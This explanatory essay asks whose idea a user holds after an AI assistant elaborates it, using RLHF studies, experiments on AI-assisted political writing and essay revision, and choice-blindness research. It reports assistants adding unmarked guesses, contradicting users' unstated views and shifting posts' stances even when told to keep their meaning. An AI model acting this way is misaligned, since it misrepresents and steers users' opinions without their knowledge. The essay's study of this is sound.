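# When an AI assistant elaborates a user's vague idea, whose idea does the user end up holding?

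## Vague ideas, detailed answers and four meanings of "whose idea"

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer typed requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. People use assistants to write letters and computer code, and also to work out what they think, by typing a half-formed idea and reading the reply. Elaboration means turning a short or vague idea into a detailed one, whether a person or an assistant does it. An assistant does it in seconds, and the user often accepts the result as what they meant. Sometimes they are right, but sometimes the assistant has supplied an answer they never had, or one they would have rejected an hour earlier, and the finished text looks much the same in either case.

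Suppose a user types "our town should do something about the empty shops". The assistant replies with a page-long plan. It argues that landlords are holding out for rents nobody will pay, so the council should tax premises that stay vacant for more than a year. It also recommends giving start-ups cheap leases and closing the main street to cars. The plan sounds reasonable, but this user drives in from the edge of town and has long thought, without saying so in the message, that the shops need more parking nearby.

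### What the plan commits the user to

A commitment is a claim, aim or choice that a text binds its author to. If the user signs the plan and sends it to the local paper, readers may fairly hold the user to everything in it, which is much more than the original sentence contained.

| Commitment in the plan | Relation to the user's idea | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The town should act on the empty shops | Stated | The user typed it |
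| Fewer empty shops would be an improvement | Implied | The request makes no sense otherwise |
| The council should lead | Implied, arguably | "Our town" could also mean traders or residents |
| High rents keep the shops empty | Added | The user gave no cause |
| Owners of vacant premises should pay a tax | Added | The user did not say who should pay |
| Start-ups should get cheap leases | Added | The user may have pictured a library, or flats |
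| The main street should close to cars | Added and contradicting | The user wants parking near the shops |

An added commitment is one the user neither stated nor implied. If it conflicts with something the user said or already thought, it also contradicts the user's idea.

What counts as "implied" is not clear-cut. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people leave out what seems obvious to them, even where the request allows several reasonable readings. It may have seemed obvious to this user that nobody would make parking harder. The assistant had no way to know that, and neither would an outsider who compared the message with the plan, so only the user can find the contradiction in the last row.

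### Why a language model settles open questions

A language model writes a reply by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of the text so far. In reports and opinion columns, people who call for reviving a high street usually go on to propose measures, and seldom add that the matter depends on who owns the buildings. So the model proposes measures too, and it draws them from what people commonly write about town centres rather than from knowledge of this one.

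Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested vague questions on deep research agents, which are assistants that run many searches and then write a long report. They took fully specified research questions and removed limits of time or place, exact technical terms, or stated preferences. With the vaguer questions, the agents took fewer of their search terms from the user's wording. More of the terms appeared nowhere in the question, the earlier searches or the retrieved documents, which suggests that they came from the model's prior learning. The accuracy of the citations did not fall significantly, but the reports covered less of what the full question had asked for.

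Training also favours answering over asking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people pairs of answers, train a second program (a reward model) to predict which answer people will choose, and adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) explain why this method discourages questions in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. Standard training maximises the average usefulness of a single reply, given the user's request and goal. A clarifying question scores low because its value comes in the next turn, which isn't counted. The people comparing answers also have to guess the user's goal, since they aren't the user.

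Detail and confidence also score well. Raters disproportionately choose longer answers, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters likewise disliked hedges more than they liked certainty. "Introduce a vacancy tax" would therefore score higher than "perhaps a vacancy tax, depending on who owns the shops". Raters are only partly responsible, though. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features such as wordiness correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models and −0.12 with those of people.

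Failure to notice that a request is vague only partly explains why models don't ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, a thousand factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models caught roughly 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, though they also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the questions, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so about 5 percent of the time. Those models are now old, but newer ones still answer without saying that they are guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) counted 471 cases in which models answered an underspecified question, and in only 27 did the answer first state an assumption or note what was missing. In the role-played service conversations between people that *Navigating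 Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) used for comparison, both sides asked for clarification at similar rates, whereas in chat logs with models the human did most of the asking.

Some of this is deliberate and defensible. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces a rule from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Under this rule, the assistant should usually "take a stab" at a request and then mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the request is too unclear. That seems right for the empty shops, since few people who type one sentence about their high street want eleven questions back. But the plan in the example follows only the first half of the rule, because it contains four guesses and doesn't mark any of them as guesses.

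### Filling in and replacement

An assistant fills in a user's idea when it settles a question the idea had left open. It replaces part of the idea when it gives a different answer to a question the user had already settled, and the user comes to hold the new answer. If the user had never thought about leases, the assistant's suggestion of cheap leases fills in the idea. If the user wanted parking but, after reading the plan, drops that wish and begins to argue for a car-free street, the assistant's answer has replaced theirs. If the user strikes out the car-free street, the assistant has only guessed wrong, because the user's view hasn't changed.

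Which of these has happened depends on what the user had in mind beforehand. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems and examines what each design assumes about the details a user leaves out. A detail may be open because any reasonable choice would do, such as whether the tax starts after twelve months or fifteen. It may be settled in the user's mind but missing from the message, as the parking is. Or the user may care about the detail but not have decided yet, and would form a preference by accepting or rejecting options when shown them. This account draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that people commit to a goal before they have settled how to reach it and fill in the plan as they go. On this view, a vague idea is an ordinary stage of having an intention.

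Unformed preferences are the difficult case. This user had never considered whether landlords or taxpayers should pay to bring the shops back, but would care about the answer. The plan makes landlords pay and the user agrees, so by the definitions above the assistant has filled in. Yet the user might also have agreed to a plan that opened with grants for struggling landlords. Ram and colleagues make the same point about systems that offer a set of candidates, where a different set would have produced a different intent. Filling in can therefore steer a person as far as replacement does, even though it overwrites no existing preference.

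Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, make this central to their criticism of current assistants. They call the failure a "Fantasia interaction", after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and cannot stop it. The assistant treats a prompt as a complete specification and acts on decisions the user has not yet made. They doubt that training assistants to ask more questions will fix this, because most such methods assume that the user has a fixed goal and has merely failed to state it. "Landlords or taxpayers?" is a poor question for someone who has no idea yet. This objection counts against quick either-or questions but not against questions in general, since Ram and colleagues describe systems whose open-ended questions help people discover what they need.

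People also hold some prior answers more firmly than others. The wish for parking might be a passing thought or a conviction held for ten years, and losing a passing thought matters less. Nearly all the systems in Ram and colleagues' review treat tentative preferences and settled decisions the same way.

### Four questions in one

The question "Whose idea is it?" combines four questions: where the content came from, whether it matches what the user had in mind, whether the user endorses it, and who the user later remembers as its source.

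A transcript largely settles where the content came from. The vacancy tax first appears in the assistant's reply, so it came from the assistant (and, further back, from the people whose writing the model learned from). But counting the words each side wrote doesn't settle it. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) compares two imagined students. One types every word of an essay whose central thesis an AI proposed, and the other dictates every goal and constraint and uses the model as a typist. The second essay may contain far less of the AI's thinking than the first, even if it has far more AI-written text.

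It is harder to establish whether the content matches what the user had in mind, because that requires a record of the user's view from before the reply. The user may also have had no view. Behavioural scientists have documented for sixty years that people answer questions without holding an opinion and construct preferences on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI training. The plan does not match the user's view on parking, and the user had no view on who should pay.

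Endorsement is the user's judgement that a text says what they mean or want. It is easy to get and does not prove that the text matches what they mean or want. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that writers mostly preferred the AI's version of their political opinion to their own, though they objected in principle to several of the changes it made. Endorsement also does not show that the user made the decisions. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study agreed with the final result but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

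The last question concerns source memory, the memory of where an idea came from. People can remember an idea but credit it to the wrong source, which is called source misattribution. Ram and colleagues warn of "induced" intents, suggestions from a system that users come to believe were their own. Users may also remember the assistant's contribution without acknowledging it. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) cites research in which people often did not consider themselves authors of AI-generated text, yet still did not publicly credit the AI. They lacked felt ownership, the sense that a text is one's own.

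Six months later, the user has sent the plan to the council and speaks at a public meeting in favour of the car-free street. Afterwards a neighbour asks where the idea came from, and the user says, sincerely, that it came to them on holiday in a town without cars. The content came from the assistant and did not match what the user had in mind, which was parking. The user now endorses it without reservation and remembers it as their own. Someone who had read the transcript would call it the assistant's idea, while someone in the audience would call it the user's, and both would be right because they would be answering different questions.

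The answers can also differ in other ways. One participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, saw that the text had moved away from their original stance. They were comfortable with that because they had kept the power to accept or reject each suggestion. The writer had knowingly endorsed a text that did not match the view they started with. Many people would call this an ordinary change of mind, and philosophers disagree about how much such knowing acceptance is worth.

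For many requests to assistants, this matters little. In an email asking to move a dentist's appointment, the assistant picks the greeting and the apology, but almost any choice would do, and the user can easily tell whether the email worked. An opinion has no such test, yet the user may vote on it, and the council may take it as evidence of what residents want. Carrying out a plan uses other people's money, including that of landlords who never saw the conversation. With personal decisions, the user has to live with the result. Jo and colleagues describe someone who asks for advice on being more productive when the real problem is burnout. The assistant gives concrete recommendations, and the cause goes unexamined. People often make such requests before they have finished deciding, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that missing or improvised preferences are common in judgements about values.

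## What assistants add and what users let stand

To measure how far an assistant's text departs from what the user would have written alone, researchers need both versions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues collected both in the experiment on political opinions mentioned above (*Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, 2026). Their sample of 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom matched the census on age, gender and race.

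Each writer received three political propositions from a pool of 100, for example that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. The writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o) then wrote its own paragraph after seeing only one of the writer's three answers. It had to produce 100 to 150 words from a rating or bullet points. If it saw the paragraph, it had to "rewrite" or "improve" it at the same length. The writer then edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and chose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

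A bare rating is a good stand-in for a vague idea. Someone who rates compulsory vaccination 80 has decided which side they are on and roughly how firmly, and the model has to supply the reasons. Unlike most people with a vague idea, these writers had just worked out their own reasons, so they were unusually well placed to notice when the model's differed.

### Few edits and a preference for the AI text

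Writers edited the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most of those edits were slight. The median similarity between the text before and after editing was 0.96, where 1 means no change. The editing rate stayed below 30% for every model and every kind of input, even when the input was only a numerical rating and the model supplied every reason itself.

Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of the 4,503 comparisons, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience can't explain this, since they had already written their own paragraphs. When Röttger and colleagues asked those who preferred the AI text why, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. That is about a third of all comparisons, which is a large share but well below the 63% in which writers preferred the AI text.

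Leaving a paragraph unedited may be harmless, because many people who find it hard to put an opinion into words recognise a good statement of it when they see one. But the writer may also have skimmed the paragraph and noticed nothing wrong. The editing rate fits either explanation. The writers weren't indifferent to the topics. On scales from 0 to 100, their median confidence in their view was 74, and their median rating of the issue's importance was 65. A warning about the AI's tendencies didn't make them edit more. Being able to edit may reassure people whether or not they do it, as it reassured the participant in *Reactive Writers*.

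### What readers saw

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes of the text and its writer, without knowing that AI had written any of them. Röttger and colleagues compared each writer's own paragraph with the AI paragraph, including the writer's edits, and excluded cases where the writer had preferred their own. On scales from 0 to 100, raters found the AI paragraphs 22.7 points more informative on average, and judged their writers 7.4 points more confident and 4.3 points more extreme in their politics. They also judged the writers more optimistic, less angry and much better educated. On nearly every scale, all three models shifted the ratings in the same direction.

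Writers wanted some of these changes, but the same paragraph also contained changes they were less willing to accept. On average, they rated their willingness to accept AI making their writing seem more informative at 72.5 out of 100, compared with 35 for making their political stance seem more extreme.

AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate. Röttger and colleagues could check this because the writers had answered some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them. On the whole, then, the added confidence and extremity didn't correct for understatement in the writers' own paragraphs. The model may well have portrayed some writers more accurately, since a person who is quite sure of something can still write a hesitant paragraph about it.

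The changes also affected readers' actions and opinions. Given 20 pence to share with a paragraph's author, readers entrusted 1.56 pence more to AI-assisted writers. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale. Both effects were strongest where the AI had most changed the impression of the writer, and AI assistance gave no significant advantage in persuasion where that impression had changed little.

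### Less input, more distortion

The model's input affected how far the AI paragraph departed from the writer's own. Readers rated 20 attributes from 0 to 100, and the figures below give the average size of the change across those attributes, regardless of direction.

| What the model saw | Average change in readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| A rating of agreement | 10.2 points |
| Bullet points with reasons | 9.8 points |
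| A full paragraph to "improve" | 5.9 points |
| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.5 points |

Giving the model the writer's reasons as bullet points helped surprisingly little compared with giving it only a number, even though reasons are the substance of an argument. A list of reasons doesn't show how strongly the writer holds each one, what they would concede to the other side, or whether they are angry or merely doubtful, so the model fills in all of that when it turns the list into prose. A full paragraph includes this information, and giving the model one roughly halved the distortion.

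This is discouraging for someone with a vague idea. The message about the empty shops contains even less than the bullet points do. Writing a clumsy paragraph first might have kept the plan closer to what the user thought, but jotting down a few reasons probably would not have helped much.

These ratings measure readers' impressions, not the number of commitments the model added. If the model replaces a writer's argument about cost with an equally confident argument about fairness, readers may rate the two paragraphs alike, even though the writer is now arguing for something else. Better grammar can change the ratings without adding any commitments, since it can make a writer seem more educated. The table therefore shows how far the text moved, but is only a rough guide to how many commitments the model added.

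The setting also limits the results. The writers were taking part in an online study, the British political questions were randomly assigned to them, and nothing depended on the text. The models date from 2025. The study documents that writers endorsed the AI paragraph, but because it measured readers' impressions, it can't show whether the writers later believed what the paragraph said or whether it replaced their own views.

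People may check more carefully when their name is at stake, but evidence from peer review suggests that a professional reputation doesn't always stop them from submitting a model's judgement as their own. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, examined reviews of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The conference forbids AI-generated reviews, and senior colleagues can see who wrote each review, yet a detection program classed 21% of the 2026 reviews as AI-generated. Among papers with one wholly human and one wholly AI-generated review, scores in the AI reviews were about a full point higher on average, and those reviews put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. Reviewers who hand the job to a model are presumably not the most careful ones, and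 nobody knows what scores they would have given on their own.

### Edits that change the meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays about self-driving cars to test whether an assistant changes a user's ideas even when asked only to correct the mistakes in a full draft. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised them in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

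The researchers compared the revised essays using a program that gives each text a position in space, with similar meanings close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way, in many different directions. The models moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits. Much of that shared shift was towards support for self-driving cars.

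One grammar edit shows how this happens. In a single sentence, a student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and added a condition, that America is unready only until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence doesn't work as an argument, because benefits that outweigh the drawbacks are no reason to wait.

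Distances between texts partly reflect wording, so a large movement does not necessarily mean a changed opinion. The expert's comments may also have invited changes of content, although Abdulhai and colleagues found that including them reduced the drift. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) report a milder effect in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which draws on more than 880,000 texts. When models polished a text, its core content survived, but the variation in how complex people's writing was fell by 21 to 50%. The two findings are compatible because an essay can keep its topic and most of its points while losing a "perhaps" or a "not". Those words barely affect how similar two texts are overall, but they determine what the author has committed to.

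Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, looked for this kind of change. They had nine models improve social media posts, or turn one-sentence arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. They instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text before and after, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The following table shows how often a text changed sides when rewritten by GPT-5.6 Luna, a far more recent model than those in the British experiment.

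| Topic | Texts against that came out in favour | Texts in favour that came out against |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Feminism | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Older and smaller models did worse. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour. The classifiers misjudge nearly one in five posts about feminism, but random mistakes would not produce such a one-sided shift.

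Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. One post expressed alarm about cracking ice, then used a hashtag that called climate change a hoax. The model Ministral 3 read the alarm literally, dropped the hashtag and returned a call for climate action. A user would surely catch that change. Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed that users would catch all such reversals and left them out of their main analysis. Even in posts that stayed on the same side, the models shifted the opinions expressed in a consistent direction on most topics. A user who edits one paragraph in four is likely to let these shifts through.

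The opinion an assistant gives when asked only moderately predicts which way it will push other people's posts, with a correlation of 0.41 across models and topics. On atheism, the models gave favourable statements but tended to make posts about it more religious.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily, and the share of neutral essays among these heavy users was 69% higher than among people without AI. This seems at first to contradict the finding that AI makes writers sound more extreme. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more. Another possible explanation is that the model overstates a view the user has expressed but supplies a neutral one when the user has expressed nothing.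 The British writers had given the model a position, through a rating, reasons or a paragraph, and it argued that position more forcefully. An American who only passed on the essay question had given it no position, and the default answer to an open question is an even-handed essay.

The heavy users felt less ownership of their essays than people who wrote without AI. They said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. The people who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without AI, and felt the same way about their work as that group did.

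### Why similar texts point to the model

If an assistant only brings out what each user already had in mind, its elaborations should differ at least as much as the users do. Explaining an opinion brings out differences that a rating hides. Two people who both rate a proposition at 80 may give different reasons, one talking about a sick parent and the other about public spending. If many people's elaborated opinions are instead more alike than the opinions they write themselves, something they share must have supplied part of the detail, and the obvious candidate is the model.

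Röttger and colleagues found this narrowing on 22 of their 29 attributes. For perceived confidence, the spread of ratings (standard deviation) fell from 24.1 points for the writers' own paragraphs to 20.5 for the AI ones. Average confidence also rose, which suggests that writers who had sounded hesitant generally moved further than those who already sounded sure.

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this kind of pull with a simple formula. If *x* is the opinion in the user's text, the opinion in the assistant's version is *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the position that the assistant leaves unchanged and *m*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the user's own opinion keeps. If *m* = 0.8 and *ν* = 0.7, a post at 0.2 becomes 0.30 and a post at 0.8 becomes 0.78, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.48. In their model of a social network, people also adjust their views to the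 posts they read, which the assistant has already altered. The pull therefore acts again in every round and can move the average opinion much further than any single edit would.

The British figures alone don't prove that the model was the source. A scale that ends at 100 squeezes ratings together when everyone's confidence rises. Correcting grammar also removes differences between writers that had nothing to do with their opinions. An older experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), provides more direct evidence because it recorded every keystroke. Thirty-eight experienced writers produced 300 essays on questions such as what students learn at school. They wrote some alone, some with suggestions from GPT-3 and some with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback.

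With either model, writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions, and the model contributed about a third of the characters. The researchers also broke each essay into key points and credited a point to the model if it had produced more than half of the matching sentence. By that measure, the model supplied about 40% of the points in a typical essay.

Essays by different people on the same topic were more alike when the writers had used InstructGPT. The average similarity between their key points was 0.166, compared with 0.154 for people writing alone, a small but statistically significant difference. Keystroke data show that the extra similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed. The text the writers typed themselves was as varied as that of people writing alone.

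GPT-3 contributed just as much text and as many key points, yet the essays written with it were not significantly more alike than those people wrote alone. So although convergence is evidence that detail came from the model, we can't infer from its absence that the detail came from the user. A model with more varied suggestions could supply just as much of what people end up saying without making their texts more alike.

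Newer work finds the same narrowing in product ideas. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reviews Cheng and Gao's study of 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products. The share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT's release. Much else changed in the technology business in those years, including a rush of investors and founders into AI. But the fall was steepest in the categories where AI could most easily help with ideas, as one would expect if assistants were partly responsible.

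In one brainstorming task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that 94% of the ideas people had with ChatGPT shared concepts with others, and nine participants independently gave their toy the same name. None of the ideas people had without AI overlapped with anyone else's. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that this was the extreme case among the tasks in that research, so it is no guide to the usual size of the effect, but it does show how the overlap arises. Everyone using ChatGPT drew on the same model, which returns its most probable answers most often. Those answers tend to be good, so each person's result improved even as the group's results became more alike.

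*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* reports that each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a tool that didn't use AI, but the group's ideas as a whole were less varied. None of the participants could have noticed this from their own screen, and the nine people who came up with the same name had no reason to suspect that it wasn't theirs alone.

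## Choice blindness: defending an answer one did not give

People who leave an AI paragraph unedited may agree with it or may just have noticed nothing wrong. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to tell these cases apart. They give people an answer they have just rejected, present it as the one they chose, and ask them to explain it. Choice blindness means failing to notice that an option or answer is not the one you chose. People who fail to notice often go on to defend what they were given.

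### The hidden swap

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) borrowed their method from card magic. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, for some pairs, explained the choice. Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs. In three pairs, each photograph had a copy of the other face hidden behind it, and the experimenter slid across the face the participant had rejected.

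The researchers counted a swap as detected if the participant showed any sign at the time of noticing that something was wrong. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions, starting with what the participant thought of the experiment. They then revealed the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped pictures. They counted these late claims separately, even when the person also picked out pictures that hadn't been swapped.

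Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, participants detected 46 of 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. All forms of detection together came to no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited time noticed more than those who had two or five seconds, but they still caught no more than 27% of swaps on the spot, even when the faces were clearly different. Before revealing the trick, the experimenter described it as a hypothetical experiment, and 84% of the people who had missed every swap said they would have noticed.

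People explained choosing the swapped faces much as they explained their real choices. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found both kinds equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped face had. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) gives the example of a participant who said "I liked the earrings", although the woman they had preferred wore none. This is confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons that cannot be the real reasons for a choice. In other cases some trace of the first choice had survived, and the explanation fitted only the original face. One person praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a different, solemn woman.

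Psychologists already knew that people misreport their reasons. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out identical pairs of stockings. People strongly favoured the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality or knit. The result shows that the group as a whole was wrong about its reasons, but it can't establish that any particular person was. A hidden swap lets researchers compare each person's explanation with the choice they saw that person make.

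### What people choose afterwards

A missed swap can also change later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between the same pairs of faces twice, with swaps only in the first round. The second choice matched the first 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, 56.6% of the time after a swap, and only 43.8% of the time after a swap the person had missed. So more often than not, people who missed a swap went on to choose the face they had originally turned down. They also rated that face more highly at the end, when they saw each picture on its own.

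The participants had looked at the swapped face for longer, and familiarity alone can make a face more appealing. The researchers therefore had another 20 people spend ten seconds holding the face they knew they had rejected. These people repeated their first choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% in a group that received swaps. Familiarity can't account for the whole effect, though the groups were small.

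Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory as the explanation. On this theory, people infer their own preferences partly from what they appear to have done, as they would infer someone else's, so someone who believes they picked a face infers that they like it. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, produced the reverse error. Participants confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action, and this too changed their later preferences.

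People who miss a swap have usually taken in both options. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, gave 37 students a memory test about 15 minutes after a computerised version of the task. The students recognised the faces about equally well whether they had missed the swap or caught it. But they were worse at remembering whether a face was the one they had chosen if they had missed the swap. They were right 72.6% of the time after a swap they had caught and 43.6% of the time after one they had missed, which is slightly worse than guessing.

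The Lund group's eye-tracking data suggest that participants who don't report a swap have missed it, rather than noticed it and kept quiet out of politeness. Participants' pupils widened when they reported a swap, but after unreported swaps their pupils looked the same as after ordinary choices. However, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites newer pupil measurements suggesting that some people do register a swap without reporting it. Politeness is still a poor explanation for why participants would later choose the face they had rejected, unless they guessed the purpose of the study and played along.

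### From faces to moral and political views

The effect also occurs with taste and smell. At a supermarket stall, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked one, and then sampled what they thought was their choice again from a jar with a hidden second chamber that held the other option. According to Johansson, Hall and Chater, they detected no more than a third of the swaps, and fewer than half even of those between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit.

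James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected in 2006 that few people care deeply about jam or about which of two strangers is prettier, and suggested that moral decisions would be less prone to confabulation. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, describes how the Lund group tested this with a paper questionnaire on a clipboard. Participants rated how far they agreed with moral statements, turned the page, and later turned back to discuss their answers. In the meantime, a lightly glued slip had peeled off the first page and exposed reversed versions of some statements, while the ratings stayed the same. Someone who had strongly agreed that buying sex is "morally reprehensible" where the law permits it now appeared to have strongly agreed that it is "morally defensible".

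Participants read the altered statement aloud, and the experimenter repeated the position it implied before asking for reasons. Strandberg reports that participants accepted about 60% of the false answers, while Johansson and colleagues (2013) report a 50% detection rate. By either figure, people notice altered moral views more often than swapped faces, so Moore and Haggard were partly right.

In a later study, during the last month of a Swedish general election campaign, the group surveyed 162 people on 12 issues that divided the two main coalitions. An experimenter secretly copied each answer sheet with some answers reversed and pasted the copy over the original. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers. The experimenter then added up the answers, and the total favoured the coalition the participant opposed. Of all participants, 92% accepted this total as their own, and 45%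 moved towards it when asked again how they would vote. The 45% includes 10% who switched coalitions and 19% who went from firm support to undecided.

Accepting a false answer does not always change a person's broader judgement. During the 2016 US presidential election, the researchers asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 leadership traits, and then moved many of the more extreme ratings towards the middle. In person, 136 participants corrected 12% of these changes, and in an online version 498 participants corrected 41%. Most people explained their supposed moderation without difficulty. One Trump supporter said, "I guess I fall somewhere in the middle". Yet participants' overall ratings of the two candidates did not differ from those of a control group.

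### Explaining a false answer makes it last

These surveys measured people's views only during the interview. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues followed people for a week in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They ran the same experiment twice, with 140 participants and then 232, most of them students in their early twenties.

Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements about Swedish policy, on a line from 0 to 100. One statement was that the state should take over schools from local councils. They also marked how sure they were. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The software had already moved two of those marks across the midpoint, each to a random position well inside the other half of the scale.

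Participants read each statement aloud and said where their mark stood and whether this meant that they agreed. The experimenter asked only half of them why they held the view, and didn't argue or offer reasons. Every answer had a "change" button next to it, and the experimenter pointed this out to participants who hesitated. A few minutes later, the participants filled in a paper survey that repeated the four statements among others. They filled in another about a week after the first session.

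Participants accepted 51.6% of the false answers in the first experiment and 49.6% in the second. The table below shows the average movement towards the false answer across both experiments combined, in points on the 100-point scale.

| What the participant did with the false answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it and explained it | 30 | 20 |
| Accepted it without explaining it | 20 | 10 |
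| Corrected it | 3 to 4 | 2 |

Many participants changed sides. Minutes after accepting a false answer, they put their new mark on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer in 73% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. A week later, the figures were 41% and 47%. Among the answers that nobody had altered, only 12% and 17% had crossed the midpoint after a week. The participants had spent that week with their usual friends and news, and nobody had reminded them of the false answer.

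The effect of explaining should be interpreted with caution because it appears only among the false answers that people accepted. People were randomly assigned to explain, but whether they accepted a false answer was not random. In both experiments, those asked to explain corrected roughly ten percentage points more of the false answers than the others did, though the difference was not statistically significant in either. The false answers they still accepted may therefore have been on questions where their original opinions were weaker. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, being asked to explain made no significant difference to the later shift. Plausibly, explaining makes people more likely to catch a false answer, but fixes it more firmly in those who don't catch it.

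Talking for longer did not add to the effect among people who accepted the false answer. But among those who corrected it, the ones who took longer ended up somewhat closer to the false answer. The researchers' informal impression was that these participants had often begun to argue for the false position before correcting it. If so, an answer can influence someone who goes on to reject it. In the example of the empty shops, a user who thinks up a few advantages of a car-free street and then deletes it from the plan might still end up slightly more favourable to it.

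Strandberg and colleagues don't regard their participants as irrational. Someone who has accepted a false answer has two conflicting pieces of evidence about their own view, a memory and a written record. A few minutes later, participants' answers had shifted by an average of about half the distance the software had moved the mark, as one would expect if people gave the memory and the record equal weight. The researchers find the result encouraging because it shows that people can find reasons for positions other than their own.

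### Who catches a false answer

Participants were more likely to correct a false answer when they had been confident in their original one. In the first experiment, confidence in the original answer averaged 70 out of 100 when participants corrected the false answer and 56 when they accepted it. In the second experiment, the averages were 77 and 58. Participants were also more likely to correct a false answer when their original was extreme rather than moderate. But among those who accepted a false answer, confidence in the original did not predict how far their views then shifted.

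The second experiment included the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who solved more of them corrected more false answers. Left-leaning participants also corrected more, probably because more of them held strong views. Being involved in politics made no difference.

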